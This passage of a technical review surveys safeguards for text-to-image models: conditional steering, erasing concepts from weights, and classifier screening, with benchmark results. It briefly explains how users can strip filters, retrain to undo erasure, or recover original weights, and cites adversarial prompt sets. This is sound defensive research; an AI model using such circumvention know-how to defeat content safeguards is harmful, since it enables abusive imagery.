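Here $\epsilon_h$ is the prediction for a general description of target $h$, formed by averaging the embeddings of a few phrases such as "violence" and "weapon". The score depends only on the angle between the two directions. Kil and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6 for the adversarial nudity prompts, an angle of about 53 degrees. For violence they chose 0.35, or about 70 degrees, so steering starts much more readily. Once the score passes the threshold, a latch keeps steering on for all the remaining steps. This prevents the correction from switching on and off, but it also means that one false alarm on a benign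 image affects the rest of its generation.

**Where to steer.** EBSG uses the cross-attention layers to find the affected region. It runs a family's harmful phrases through these layers and records how strongly each location responds. A second map does the same with the averaged embedding of the family's example images, which can catch content that a prompt implies without naming. Each response $A$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, becomes a mask value:

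$$M = \text{sigmoid}\big(10\,(A - \beta)\big)$$

At each location, the method takes the larger of the text and image values for each family, then assigns the location to the family with the highest value. When several targets are active, the method compares the families of all of them, so each location belongs to one family of one target at a time.

The masks have soft edges, and the background receives some steering too. Kil and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 in the text mask for nudity, which gives a location with no response a value of 0.27 before smoothing, over a quarter of full strength.

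**How to steer.** Within each region, EBSG moves the prediction away from the family's harmful phrases and towards their safe substitutes:

$$\hat\epsilon = \tilde\epsilon + s_h \sum_f M_f \odot \big(\epsilon_{\text{safe},f} - \epsilon_{\text{harm},f}\big)$$

The term $\tilde\epsilon$ is the usual guided prediction, $s_h$ is the strength for target $h$, $f$ runs over the families, and $\odot$ multiplies location by location. Negative guidance only steers the image away from the target, so the result could be anything else, including a collapsed image. A substitute gives the sampler something definite to draw. Each family needs its own substitute, because replacing all violent content with a handshake would make little sense when the target is a pool of blood.

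A region can contain two targets at once. Kil and colleagues tested one prompt that combined nudity with violence and tracked the locations that initially matched both targets. At the start, the method assigned 97% of these locations to nudity. By step 20 of 50, it assigned 72% to violence. The method can thus handle overlapping targets one after the other, although a single prompt doesn't show how reliably it does so.

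### What each decision contributes

EBSG reached a safety rate of 84.2% on MMA-Diffusion's adversarial nudity prompts and an FID of 6.31 on COCO, compared with 75.4% and 8.96 for SAFREE. Two models with retrained weights disturbed benign images even less as measured by FID (4.91 and 4.73), but they had lower safety rates (71.1% and 81.3%) and slightly lower CLIP scores. Conditional steering therefore did not protect benign prompts best on every measure. Choi and colleagues found the opposite FID ranking, with 36.05 for CRG and 53.39 for ESD, one of the two retrained models, but neither group tested the other's method.

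To see which parts of EBSG matter, Kil and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used 60 prompts from each of the seven I2P categories and suppressed one target at a time. The same vision-language model graded the images, and the table gives averages over the categories.

| Version | Safety rate | Fully harmful | Off-topic | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 35.0% | 63.1% | 1.9% | 0.265 |
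| Complete EBSG | 73.6% | 12.1% | 14.3% | 0.255 |
| Without the "when" gate | 63.8% | 18.3% | 17.9% | 0.240 |
| Without the text mask | 65.7% | 18.3% | 16.0% | 0.255 |
| Without the image mask | 65.0% | 16.4% | 18.6% | 0.258 |
| Families merged into one | 67.6% | 12.6% | 19.8% | – |

Without the gate, steering acts at every step for every prompt. The CLIP score on benign prompts falls from 0.255 to 0.240, as expected. More surprisingly, suppression also gets worse. The average safety rate drops from 73.6% to 63.8%, and the share of fully harmful results for shocking images rises from 3.3% to 35.0%. Kil and colleagues attribute the damage to excessive intervention. The method may also be steering the wrong regions, because the earliest masks come from a latent that is still almost pure noise.

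The effect varies between targets. For illegal activity, the safety rate was 5 points higher without the gate, but with 60 prompts that is a difference of three images.

The two masks complement each other. Removing the text mask lowered the safety rate most for harassment, from 63.3% to 40.0%, while removing the image mask lowered it most for self-harm, from 58.3% to 35.0%. Each test kept one of the masks, so these results don't show how much would be lost by steering the whole image.

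### Suppress, balance or release

In most steering methods, one unsafe text determines what to avoid, whether it is present, which way to push and for how long. *Decoupled Safety Control*, which *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) presents as an add-on for SLD and SAFREE, separates these jobs. At each step it chooses one of three routes:

- **Suppress** applies an extra correction against the target.
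- **Balance** first removes most of the part of the correction that overlaps with the benign content of the prompt.
- **Release** adds nothing, which leaves the original SLD or SAFREE step in place. It does not switch the safeguard off.

The add-on can use suppression or balance only if the proposed correction is compatible with the benign content, has limited overlap with it and acts on a large enough part of the latent. It takes whichever passing route has the strongest evidence of the target. If neither passes, it releases.

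The balance route changes a correction $v$ into

$$v - \gamma\,\frac{v \cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\,h$$

where $h$ is the direction of the benign content and $\gamma$ grows from 0 to 1 with the overlap. Take $h$ as (1, 0) and $v$ as (0.50, 0.87), which gives an overlap of 0.5. The limit on overlap is 0.56, so $\gamma$ is 0.5/0.56, or 0.89, and the correction becomes (0.05, 0.87). It still acts against the target but hardly touches the benign content. During the last 28% of the steps, the extra correction gradually fades.

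With the add-on, SAFREE's harmful rate on MMA-Diffusion fell from 60.1% to 16.7%, and SLD's fell from 88.1% to 16.9%. Replacing any one stage of the add-on with SAFREE's default behaviour raised the rate to between 39% and 49%. FID on COCO improved for both safeguards, but CLIP scores fell by about 0.6, so the images matched benign prompts slightly less well.

The add-on also lowered SAFREE's average harmful rate on CoPro, a set of prompts in seven unsafe categories. The rate fell from 15.3% to 8.8% according to an automatic classifier and from 13.0% to 10.7% according to human raters.

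### Gates inside the network

Activation steering changes the activations, which are the numbers passed between the network's layers, instead of the finished noise prediction. The simplest version computes the average activations for safe and unsafe prompts and adds the difference to every generation. Linear-ACT, a more flexible linear version, also rescales each activation.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) found that linear steering often damages benign images. They proposed Conditioned Activation Transport, which replaces an activation $z$ with

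$$z' = z + \alpha\,C(\bar z)\,\big(T(\bar z) - \bar z\big)$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average activation over all positions in the layer, $\alpha$ is the strength, $C$ is a gate that equals 0 or 1, and $T$ is a small neural network that maps unsafe activations to safe ones. Because $T$ is non-linear, it can move different kinds of unsafe content in different directions. The same shift applies at every position, so the method can control when steering happens but not where.

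Chrabąszcz and colleagues collected 2,300 pairs of closely matched safe and unsafe prompts to train $T$. In one pair, the safe prompt describes a person growing lettuce in a hydroponic system at home, and in the unsafe prompt the crop is marijuana. They trained $T$ to map the activations of each unsafe prompt to those of its safe counterpart. An optional second loss term penalises changes to activations that are already safe, so $T$ itself learns something like a gate.

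They tested Z-Image and Infinity, a model that predicts an image piece by piece instead of removing noise. They measured harmful rates on held-out unsafe prompts and CLIP scores on benign COCO prompts.

| Method | Z-Image, harmful rate | Z-Image, CLIP score | Infinity, harmful rate | Infinity, CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.9% | 0.35 | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| Adding the average difference, no gate | 10.9% | 0.34 | 12.2% | 0.32 |
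| Linear-ACT, no gate | 1.7% | 0.08 | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Linear-ACT, box gate | 2.6% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.25 |
| Trained map with penalty, no gate | 7.0% | 0.33 | 2.2% | 0.18 |
| Trained map with penalty, box gate | 9.6% | 0.23 | 4.8% | 0.32 |

Linear-ACT without a gate looks almost perfectly safe, but its CLIP scores show that images collapse even for benign prompts. The box gate reduces this damage by allowing steering only when an activation falls within the range of the unsafe examples. Adding the average difference, another form of linear steering, lowered the CLIP score by only 0.01 and removed about two-thirds of the harmful images.

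Results for the gates are mixed. On Infinity, the box gate raised the trained map's CLIP score from 0.18 to 0.32, but on Z-Image the trained map did better without a gate. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also designed a tighter gate, which opens only inside an ellipsoid around the unsafe examples. On Z-Image it left the harmful rate at 34.8% with every steering method, no better than without steering, presumably because it hardly ever opened and steering has no effect when the gate is closed.

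Sparse autoencoders offer another kind of switch. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a list of thousands. Some of these features respond mainly to one recognisable thing, such as exposed skin. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $v_i$, a safeguard can apply the rule

$$x' = \begin{cases} x - g\,f_i\,v_i & \text{if } f_i > \theta_i \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

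where $x$ is the activation, $\theta_i$ is the switching level and $g$ sets the strength. Cywiński and Deja (2025) developed this idea for image generators in *SAeuron*. The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so one autoencoder can serve several targets, and adding a target means choosing more features. The approach depends on finding features specific to the target. A feature that responds to skin in general would also switch on for a portrait or a swimmer.

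### What conditional steering costs

CRG slows image generation because it makes one extra noise prediction per target at every step. On the hardware Choi and colleagues used, an image took 3.20 seconds without a safeguard, 4.80 with one target and 6.42 with two. At that rate, seven targets would take about 14 seconds.

Even with one target, EBSG took 14.0 seconds per image, compared with 2.63 without a safeguard, because each step needs about 11 network evaluations instead of two. That total is consistent with two evaluations for ordinary guidance, one for the alignment score and two for each of four families. If so, each further target would add one evaluation to check for it and eight more once its gate opened. Kil and colleagues cut the time to 2.79 seconds by taking 10 steps instead of 50, but the average safety rate fell to 60.2%.

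*Decoupled Safety Control* adds only 0.16 seconds to SAFREE's 4.94, since it reuses predictions that the underlying safeguard has already made.

**Thresholds.** A setting that works for one model may not work for another. Choi and colleagues used a threshold of 30 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 75 for the larger SDXL and 0 for Stable Diffusion 3, where they also raised $k$ from 16 to 1,024. EBSG has four settings per target: the strength, the alignment threshold and a threshold for each of its two masks. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the best strength ranged from 7.5 for self-harm to 30 for harassment. Using one configuration for all seven targets lowered the average safety rate from 73.6% to 66.0%. *Decoupled Safety Control* needs less tuning because it uses one set of values for each underlying safeguard, fixed on separate prompts and reused in every test.

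CRG needs only a phrase for each target, but its results depend on the wording. When Choi and colleagues replaced their chosen terms for nudity with eight keywords from a language model, the harmful rate on MMA-Diffusion rose from 16.4% to 27.1%.

EBSG's packs take less work to build than they appear to. Kil and colleagues drafted theirs with a language model and edited them lightly, and an unedited minimal pack still achieved an average safety rate of 69.8%. For sexual content, one example image per family worked as well as 16. For hate, the safety rate rose from 61.7% with one image to 65.0% with eight. Operators still have to check each pack for missing families and unsuitable substitutes, using harmful and benign prompts that they did not use to build it.

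## Removing several targets from the model's weights

Users who download a model can delete the steering code or disable Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, which replaces flagged images with black ones. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 online tutorial on removing that filter in five seconds. The strongest argument for erasure is that only a safeguard inside the published weights stays with every copy.

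The demand for unfiltered models is large. Zheng and colleagues cite a count of 40.6 million images on Civitai, a site where people share open models and their output. The share of images flagged as "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Much of that may be lawful adult material, so the figure is better evidence of what people use open models for than of harm. A developer could retrain a model from scratch on cleaned data, but Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *MACE* that this would take more than 150,000 hours of computing on A100 chips for Stable Diffusion.

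Users can also undo erasure by retraining the model on pictures of the target. Only one person needs to do this once, because others can then copy the retrained model. Even if nobody retrains the model, a prompt might still bring back an erased target. Zheng and colleagues do not guarantee otherwise, and they tested only text prompts, not image-editing tools or other kinds of input. If the original weights are already public, as they are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, people can keep using them.

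Erasure therefore makes misuse harder, because a user must collect images and run a training job instead of deleting some code. It probably helps most when developers apply it before releasing a model.

### Solving for new weights

The cheapest erasure methods need no training. They calculate new values for $W_K$ and $W_V$, the matrices through which a prompt reaches the image in Stable Diffusion. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, starts from two lists. For each target on the first list, the operator supplies a substitute, a harmless concept for the model to draw in its place. The second list holds protected concepts, which the edit should leave alone. UCE then finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

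$$\sum_{i \in E} \|W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^*\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{j \in P} \|W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j\|^2 + \lambda_2 \|W - W_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

Here $W_{\text{old}}$ is the original matrix, $E$ is the target list and $P$ is the list of protected concepts. The vectors $c_i$ and $c_i^*$ are the embeddings of a target and its substitute, and $c_j$ is the embedding of a protected concept. The first sum has one term per target, which is zero when the new matrix gives the target the same output that the old matrix gave the substitute. The second sum has one term per protected concept, which grows as that concept's output moves away from its original value. The last term penalises any change to the matrix. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) writes the objective in this form and sets both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$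 to 0.1.

Every term is a square, so the objective has a single lowest point, where its derivative is zero. Setting the derivative to zero and collecting the terms that contain $W$ gives

$$W \Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^\top + \lambda_1 \sum_j c_j c_j^\top + \lambda_2 I\Big) = W_{\text{old}} \Big(\sum_i c_i^* c_i^\top + \lambda_1 \sum_j c_j c_j^\top + \lambda_2 I\Big)$$

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the left-hand bracket isolates $W$. The solution is therefore "closed form", meaning it can be computed from a formula in one calculation. The two brackets differ only in the target terms, so if every substitute equalled its target, $W$ would equal $W_{\text{old}}$.

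The inverse exists only if the bracket has full rank, and each concept adds at most one to the rank. An embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, so a list of a few dozen concepts would fall far short. Gandikota and colleagues solve this by also protecting every coordinate axis, which amounts to adding the term $\lambda_2 I$. *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes that this term also helps to preserve other concepts. An earlier method, TIME, had only this protection, which penalized changes to the matrix equally in all directions, so an edit that made doctors female could do the same to teachers. Naming "teacher" as a protected concept is meant to prevent this.

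A longer target list adds terms to the sums but doesn't enlarge the matrix the computer has to invert. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that UCE took 1.5 seconds to erase 10 celebrities and 2.1 seconds to erase 100.

### When a target lies close to a protected concept

A target and a protected concept may have similar embeddings, which makes it hard for an edit to change one without changing the other. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. Let the protected embedding be $p = (1, 0)$ and the target be $c = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so both have length 1 and $\theta$ is the angle between them. The edit adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $W_{\text{old}}$ to shift the target's output by a distance $a$ without changing the protected output.

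Since $\Delta p$ must be zero, $\Delta$ can respond only to the second number of an embedding. For the target that number is $\sin\theta$, so $\Delta$ has to multiply it by

$$\frac{a}{\sin\theta}$$

This is the size of the edit. It equals $a$ at 90 degrees, $2a$ at 30 degrees and about $5.8a$ at 10 degrees.

A larger edit also disturbs other embeddings more. With the target at 10 degrees, the embedding $(0, 1)$ moves by $5.8a$, nearly six times as far as the target. Yet this embedding is at right angles to the protected concept and 80 degrees from the target, so it could represent something unrelated to either. When embeddings have 768 numbers, the edit can leave all directions at right angles to both $p$ and $c$ unchanged, and the operator can protect more concepts. But the edit can use only the part of the target's embedding at right angles to every protected concept. Each protected concept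 close to the target shortens that part and requires a larger edit.

UCE's objective allows a compromise. With the same unit-length vectors and both $\lambda$ weights at 0.1, the output for a target at 90 degrees to the protected embedding moves 91% of the intended distance, and the protected output does not change. At 10 degrees, the target's output moves 84% of that distance, but the protected output moves 80% of it too, so the protection has largely failed. Longer embeddings would change these percentages by weakening the penalty on large edits, but the choice between a large edit and poor protection would remain.

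### What the first edit misses

When Gong and colleagues used UCE to redirect "nudity" to an empty prompt, the word produced landscapes and other unrelated pictures, but the edited model could still draw nudity from other embeddings. Their method, Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure (RECE), looks for the embedding from which the edited matrices produce nearly the same keys and values as the original matrices produced for the target. It erases that embedding with the UCE formula and repeats the cycle, running three rounds in total when the target is unsafe content.

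Erasing these extra embeddings without restraint badly damaged unrelated images, so RECE favours short ones. Erasing a short vector changes the model's weights little, and erasing a zero vector would change nothing because it drops out of both brackets in the UCE formula.

The whole procedure takes about three seconds. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, NudeNet detected 646 exposed body parts in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. These counts include feet, bellies and armpits. The extra rounds reduced fidelity somewhat on COCO, where FID measured against the unedited model's images was 1.82 for UCE and 2.82 for RECE.

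### Rotating the weights instead of adding to them

UCE and RECE both add a correction to the old matrix, and an addition can change a matrix in any way at all. Sun and colleagues blame this freedom for much of the collateral damage. They tried three changes to the key and value matrices with a cat as the test concept. Multiplying every number by 0.5 made almost no difference to the cat. Rotating all the columns of a matrix together changed what the picture showed, and rotating each column separately ruined the picture. They conclude that the directions of the columns carry the meaning of a concept, while the angles between the columns support the general ability to draw. One concept is thin evidence for so broad a claim, but it motivates a stricter kind of edit:

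$$W = P\,W_{\text{old}}, \qquad P^\top P = I$$

The condition on $P$ restricts it to rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. This also limits the damage, because such a transformation can't move any output by more than twice its length, whereas the additive edit in the two-dimensional example grows without limit as the angle shrinks.

Finding $P$ is the classical orthogonal Procrustes problem. The columns of $A$ are the old outputs of the targets and the protected concepts, and the columns of $B$ are the outputs they should have. The singular value decomposition factorises $BA^\top$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, and the rotation that brings $A$ closest to $B$ is $P = UV^\top$.

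The same rigidity makes exact erasure rare. Exact erasure turns a target's output into its substitute's while leaving a protected output unchanged, which is possible only if the target and substitute outputs have the same length and make the same angle with the protected output. Each additional target adds similar conditions, and they soon conflict.

For longer lists, Sun and colleagues relax the requirement that each target land on its own substitute. They rotate the space spanned by all the targets' outputs away from the directions perpendicular to the substitutes' space. Each protected concept keeps its own term, and another term, averaged over the words in 30,000 COCO captions, protects ordinary vocabulary. In a test with 100 erased celebrities, a face-recognition program still identified 7.6% of them after exact pairing and 3.4% after the relaxed version. The relaxed version also raised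 recognition of retained celebrities from 91.4% to 94.4%.

Their test on unsafe content targeted nudity. On MMA-Diffusion, the harmful rate was 63% without a safeguard, 38% with UCE, 20% with RECE and 12% with rotation. Adding RECE-style rounds to the rotation reduced it to 1%. CLIP scores on COCO stayed within 0.4 points of the original model's throughout. Rotation appears to improve on both additive methods, but results for celebrities and nudity are weak evidence of how well it would work on a list that also contains hate and self-harm.

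### One adapter for each target

These edits mostly change how the model treats the target's own words. Lu and colleagues found that the rest of the prompt can also lead the model to draw the target, because the text encoder mixes information about the target into the embeddings of neighbouring words. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy.

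MACE, short for "mass concept erasure", was an early attempt to handle up to 100 targets, and it has three stages:

1. A closed-form edit removes the traces. It gives the words around a target the keys and values they would have had if the prompt had named a substitute, such as "sky" for "airplane".
2. For each target, MACE trains a LoRA adapter, a small correction to a matrix in the form of a product of two thin matrices. The training images are eight pictures of the target from the original model. A segmentation program marks where the target appears, and training reduces the attention between those places and the target's words.
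3. A second closed-form calculation combines the adapters.

In the second stage, training concentrates on noise levels between 200 and 400 out of 1,000, which occur late in generation. The early steps of a portrait determine only that it will contain a face, so an edit that acted on those steps to erase the actor Paul Walker could also affect other people called Paul.

The simplest way to combine the adapters would be a weighted sum:

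$$W' + \sum_i \omega_i\,\Delta W_i, \qquad \sum_i \omega_i = 1$$

Here $W'$ is the matrix after the first stage and $\Delta W_i$ is the adapter for target $i$. With seven targets and equal weights, each adapter would work at one-seventh of its strength, and would also act on the words for the other six targets. Lu and colleagues found that this interference weakened erasure. MACE instead solves for a single matrix $W^*$ that minimises

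$$\sum_i \sum_{e \in T_i} \|W^* e - (W' + \Delta W_i)\,e\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{e \in P} \|W^* e - W_{\text{old}}\, e\|^2$$

where $T_i$ contains the embeddings for target $i$ and $P$ contains the protected ones. For the words of each target, the fused matrix should reproduce what that target's adapter does alone and at full strength. This is another least-squares problem with a solution like UCE's.

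Fusion removes the dilution, but as in the two-dimensional example, targets with nearly parallel embeddings can still conflict. If their adapters require different outputs, the fused matrix needs either a large change or a compromise between those outputs.

### Protecting the broader category

Training a separate adapter for each target is wasteful when many targets resemble one another, and it can damage the broader concept they share. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) observed in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* that Stable Diffusion became worse at drawing people in general as they erased more celebrities. Their method, SuPLoRA, uses a language model to group targets under broader categories, such as "person" for celebrities and "bird" for macaws and eagles. It then trains one adapter per group while protecting the model's ability to draw the broader category.

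With an adapter in place, a layer turns an embedding $h$ into

$$W h + A B h$$

SuPLoRA fixes $B$ before training and adjusts only $A$. It makes the rows of $B$ orthogonal to the main directions in the embeddings of the category's descriptions. For an embedding $h$ that lies along those directions, $Bh$ is zero, so the adapter has no effect whatever $A$ is. Training combines MACE's reduction of attention with ordinary noise prediction in the parts of the picture outside the target. MACE's fusion step then merges the groups.

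This protection also has a drawback. $B$ passes on only the part of a target's embedding that its category doesn't share. If the target lies at an angle $\theta$ to the category, that part has length at most $\sin\theta$, so $A$ has to be correspondingly large for targets close to their category.

Tu and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time. The CLIP score on prompts for the broader categories was 25.19 with an ordinary adapter, 26.08 with $B$ fixed at random values, and 26.21 with $B$ chosen as described. Most of the improvement therefore came from training fewer parameters. The choice of $B$ mattered somewhat more for retained celebrities, whose recognition rate was 79.1% with the ordinary adapter, 81.1% with random $B$, and 83.4% with the chosen $B$.

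They also erased 30 celebrities, 30 kinds of object and four pornographic concepts from one model, a more varied list than most studies use. A classifier still recognised 4.2% of the erased objects, compared with 9.2% after MACE. MACE did slightly better on celebrities, at 6.3% against 7.5%.

Tu and colleagues acknowledge that suppression may weaken when targets have little in common. This limits the method's use on a list like I2P's, because hate, self-harm and nudity have no obvious parent category. Putting each of I2P's seven categories in its own group would again require one adapter per target.

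### Training on the path that the edited model takes

Each sampling step starts from the latent that the previous step produced. An edited model therefore drifts away from the original model's path, and after a few steps it can reach latents that its training never covered. Zheng and colleagues argue that this mismatch explains why erasure so often remains incomplete. Their method, OPSD-Erase, trains the model on the latents that it reaches after each round of editing. ("OPSD" stands for on-policy self-distillation, and "on-policy" refers to this use of the model's own output.)

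A round of training has four steps:

1. The current model generates an image from a prompt for the target, such as "a photo of a cat", in 10 sampling steps. The program stores every latent along the way.
2. At each stored latent $x_j$, the program computes the model's next latent for the target prompt $c_1$.
3. At the same latent, a frozen copy of the original model computes its next latent for a safe prompt $c_2$, such as "a photo of a dog".
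4. Training adjusts LoRA adapters in the attention layers to bring the two results together.

If $\mu$ denotes the next latent, the loss is

$$\sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\mu_{\text{edited}}(x_j, c_1) - \mu_{\text{original}}(x_j, c_2)\big\|^2$$

Half of the training prompts are anchor prompts, benign requests such as "a teapot on a table". On these, the edited model has to match the original model.

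To remove a longer list of targets, Zheng and colleagues write separate prompt pairs for each target and pool them in equal proportions so that no one target dominates. They used 2,360 prompts to erase the seven I2P categories together. SLD describes its unsafe concepts in a single text, which doesn't allow this control over the proportions.

To test their explanation, they ran several edited models on prompts for a target and measured how far each step fell from the safe step. For CA, which learns from a fixed set of the original model's images, this error grew as the model moved further from its original path. For UCE and SPM (another adapter-based method), the error was substantial at every distance. OPSD-Erase kept the error low throughout, but its training minimises that same error, so the harmful rates of the finished images are better evidence.

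The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Sexual content is the only target in the middle three columns, and all seven I2P categories are targets in the last.

| Safeguard | Harmful rate, I2P | Harmful rate, MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score, benign prompts | Harmful rate, seven targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 79.0% | 30.97 | 35.6% |
| SLD | 17.3% | 64.3% | 29.78 | 20.8% |
| SAFREE | 10.2% | 44.6% | 26.79 | 8.8% |
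| UCE | 8.2% | 30.8% | 30.92 | 15.6% |
| RECE | 6.3% | 23.1% | 30.79 | 8.5% |
| MACE | 7.1% | 10.6% | 28.84 | 5.6% |
| OPSD-Erase | 0.5% | 0.6% | 30.79 | 4.0% |

With one target, every erasure method suppresses more than either steering method. With seven targets, the trained methods still suppress more than the steering methods, but UCE lets through nearly twice as many harmful images as SAFREE, and RECE only matches SAFREE. Zheng and colleagues took some of the figures for other methods from earlier papers, so small differences between rows mean little, but OPSD-Erase's advantage on sexual content is too large to dismiss. Its main practical drawback is the computation needed for training, because the current model has to generate new images in every round.

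### What to draw instead

Every method described so far needs a harmless substitute for the target, and the choice affects how much of the user's request is kept. UCE usually replaces nudity with an empty prompt. A user who asks for a nude then gets an unrelated landscape, which is safe but counts as collapse. For an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues use "art", which keeps more of the request.

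MACE replaces the target with its broader category, or with a generic concept where no suitable category exists. SuPLoRA also protects the category, which works only if the category is harmless. "Person" is a reasonable parent for a list of celebrities, but if the targets were particular kinds of weapon, the obvious parent would be "weapon", and SuPLoRA would protect the content the operator wants to remove. The relaxed form of rotation may produce a result somewhere between several substitutes, which Sun and colleagues concede makes it less suitable for precise editing.

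OPSD-Erase requires the most specific choice of replacement, since each training prompt needs a safe counterpart with the same structure. Zheng and colleagues redirect explicit prompts to clothed people and self-harm prompts to scenes of support or recovery. They warn that a poor choice can teach the model an unnatural or biased replacement. For example, if all the clothed people in the training pairs were young women, the edited model might draw young women whenever a user asked for a nude figure.

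Another problem arises when the substitute for one target is itself on the target list. UCE, MACE and OPSD-Erase all take the substitute's output from the original model, before any erasure, so the edited model may learn to draw one unsafe concept in place of another. In a test with everyday objects, Zheng and colleagues replaced umbrellas with swords. This was harmless in their test, but an operator whose list included weapons could not use that pair. Operators need to check each substitute against the whole list as well as against its own target.

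### Models that share weights between text and image

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the cross-attention layers process only text, so editing them can change how the model processes a prompt without changing the matrices that process the picture. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that UCE's formula suits any model with linear cross-attention projections. MACE is less portable because its adapters need training on a denoising schedule. It therefore can't work on autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece.

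FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, but some of its components handle only text. Sun and colleagues applied their rotation to some of FLUX's embedding layers and showed example images in which the rotation removed objects, styles, celebrities and unsafe content.

Z-Image is harder to edit, because the same query, key and value matrices process text tokens and image patches. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that applying earlier training methods directly to these matrices made the model produce noise. Zeroing the attention to a target's token worked on plain prompts but failed when the wording changed. On the adversarial set Ring-A-Bell, it reduced the harmful rate only from the unprotected model's 92.6% to 82.8%.

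Their solution, Z-Erase, applies its adapter only to the text tokens:

$$H'_{\text{image}} = H_{\text{image}} W, \qquad H'_{\text{text}} = H_{\text{text}}\,(W + \Delta W)$$

Here $H$ holds the activations that enter a layer. The image patches still pass through the original matrix, so the adapter cannot directly corrupt how the model processes them.

Z-Erase needs no substitute. It trains an adapter to predict the velocity without a prompt, minus twice the direction towards the unwanted concept, which builds in a form of negative guidance. A second loss reduces attention to the target's words, and a third penalises changes in how the model handles benign prompts. The weight on the third loss rises whenever a training step increases that loss by more than a set amount, and falls otherwise. At the settings for nudity and violence, the tolerated increase is about one millionth per step, or roughly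 a thousandth over the full 1,000 steps.

On Z-Image Turbo, Z-Erase reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found on I2P from 649 to 161, while the CLIP score on COCO fell only from 31.47 to 31.25. An adapted version of UCE reduced the count to 157, but its CLIP score dropped to 21.66. In a separate test targeting violence, flagged images fell from 1,086 to 324.

Jiang and colleagues handle several targets by averaging their adapters with equal weights. Lu and colleagues rejected this kind of weighted sum for Stable Diffusion because the adapters interfered. Jiang and colleagues argue that adapters limited to text stay roughly orthogonal, and that adding them at full strength would erase too much. They support the averaging with a set of example images, which is weak evidence for seven targets, where each adapter would be applied at one-seventh strength.

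The case for putting safeguards in the weights also applies less well to Z-Erase. The image patches need the original matrices, so a developer who releases the erased model has to release those matrices too. A user could then send the text through them as well and recover the original model without retraining.

OPSD-Erase doesn't have this problem, because its adapters change the shared matrices for text and image alike. A developer can merge them into the weights and publish only the result. On Z-Image, Zheng and colleagues reduced the harmful rate across the seven I2P categories from 12.2% to 4.1%. The model's score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the objects a prompt asks for, fell from 61.2 to 55.2. An approximation of ESD on the same model reduced the harmful rate to 1.3%, but its GenEval score fell to 14.5. Editing shared matrices therefore doesn't have to lower the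 GenEval score that far, probably in large part because of the anchor prompts.

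## Screening prompts and images instead of altering generation

Even OPSD-Erase lowered Z-Image's GenEval score by six points. A company that runs a model on its own servers can avoid this kind of loss by leaving the generator unchanged and adding two classifiers, one that checks the prompt and one that checks the finished image. If neither flags anything, the user receives exactly the image the model would have produced without them.

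### A separate check for each harm

Screening suits a long list of targets because the operator doesn't have to fit them all into one direction or one set of weights. Each harm can have its own classifier, with its own training data, threshold and tests, and the operator can replace one classifier without changing the rest. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that targets only child sexual abuse material. A single model can also score targets separately. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that scores each of 13 categories, so a developer can set a strict threshold for one and a lenient threshold for another.

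The model can check images for only six of its 13 categories: three for self-harm, two for violence and one for sexual content. It checks only text for hate, harassment and illicit activity, which is consistent with those harms being hard to judge from a picture. Accuracy on text also varies by category. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, is 0.95 for sexual content, 0.79 for hate and 0.64 for threatening harassment. This score depends partly on how common each category is in the test data, so the gaps are only a rough guide to differences in accuracy.

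### How a hosted service does it

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, describes three checks:

1. Classifiers compare the request with the company's policy and can refuse it before it reaches the image generator.
2. A "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to reason about content policies, examines the text and any uploaded images that go into the generator.
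3. The same model examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

OpenAI tested the service with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. An automatic grader judged 685 of the 3,112 resulting pictures to be violations. The image check caught 87.3% of these and the prompt check caught 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1% and missed 27 pictures. If their errors were unrelated, they would have missed about 20 (12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9% of 685), so the two checks miss the same pictures only slightly more often than chance would predict.

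OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) breaks the outcomes down by category. The figures below are for the Sunburst version of the model, again on prompts designed to elicit violations.

| Category | Harmless picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
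| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
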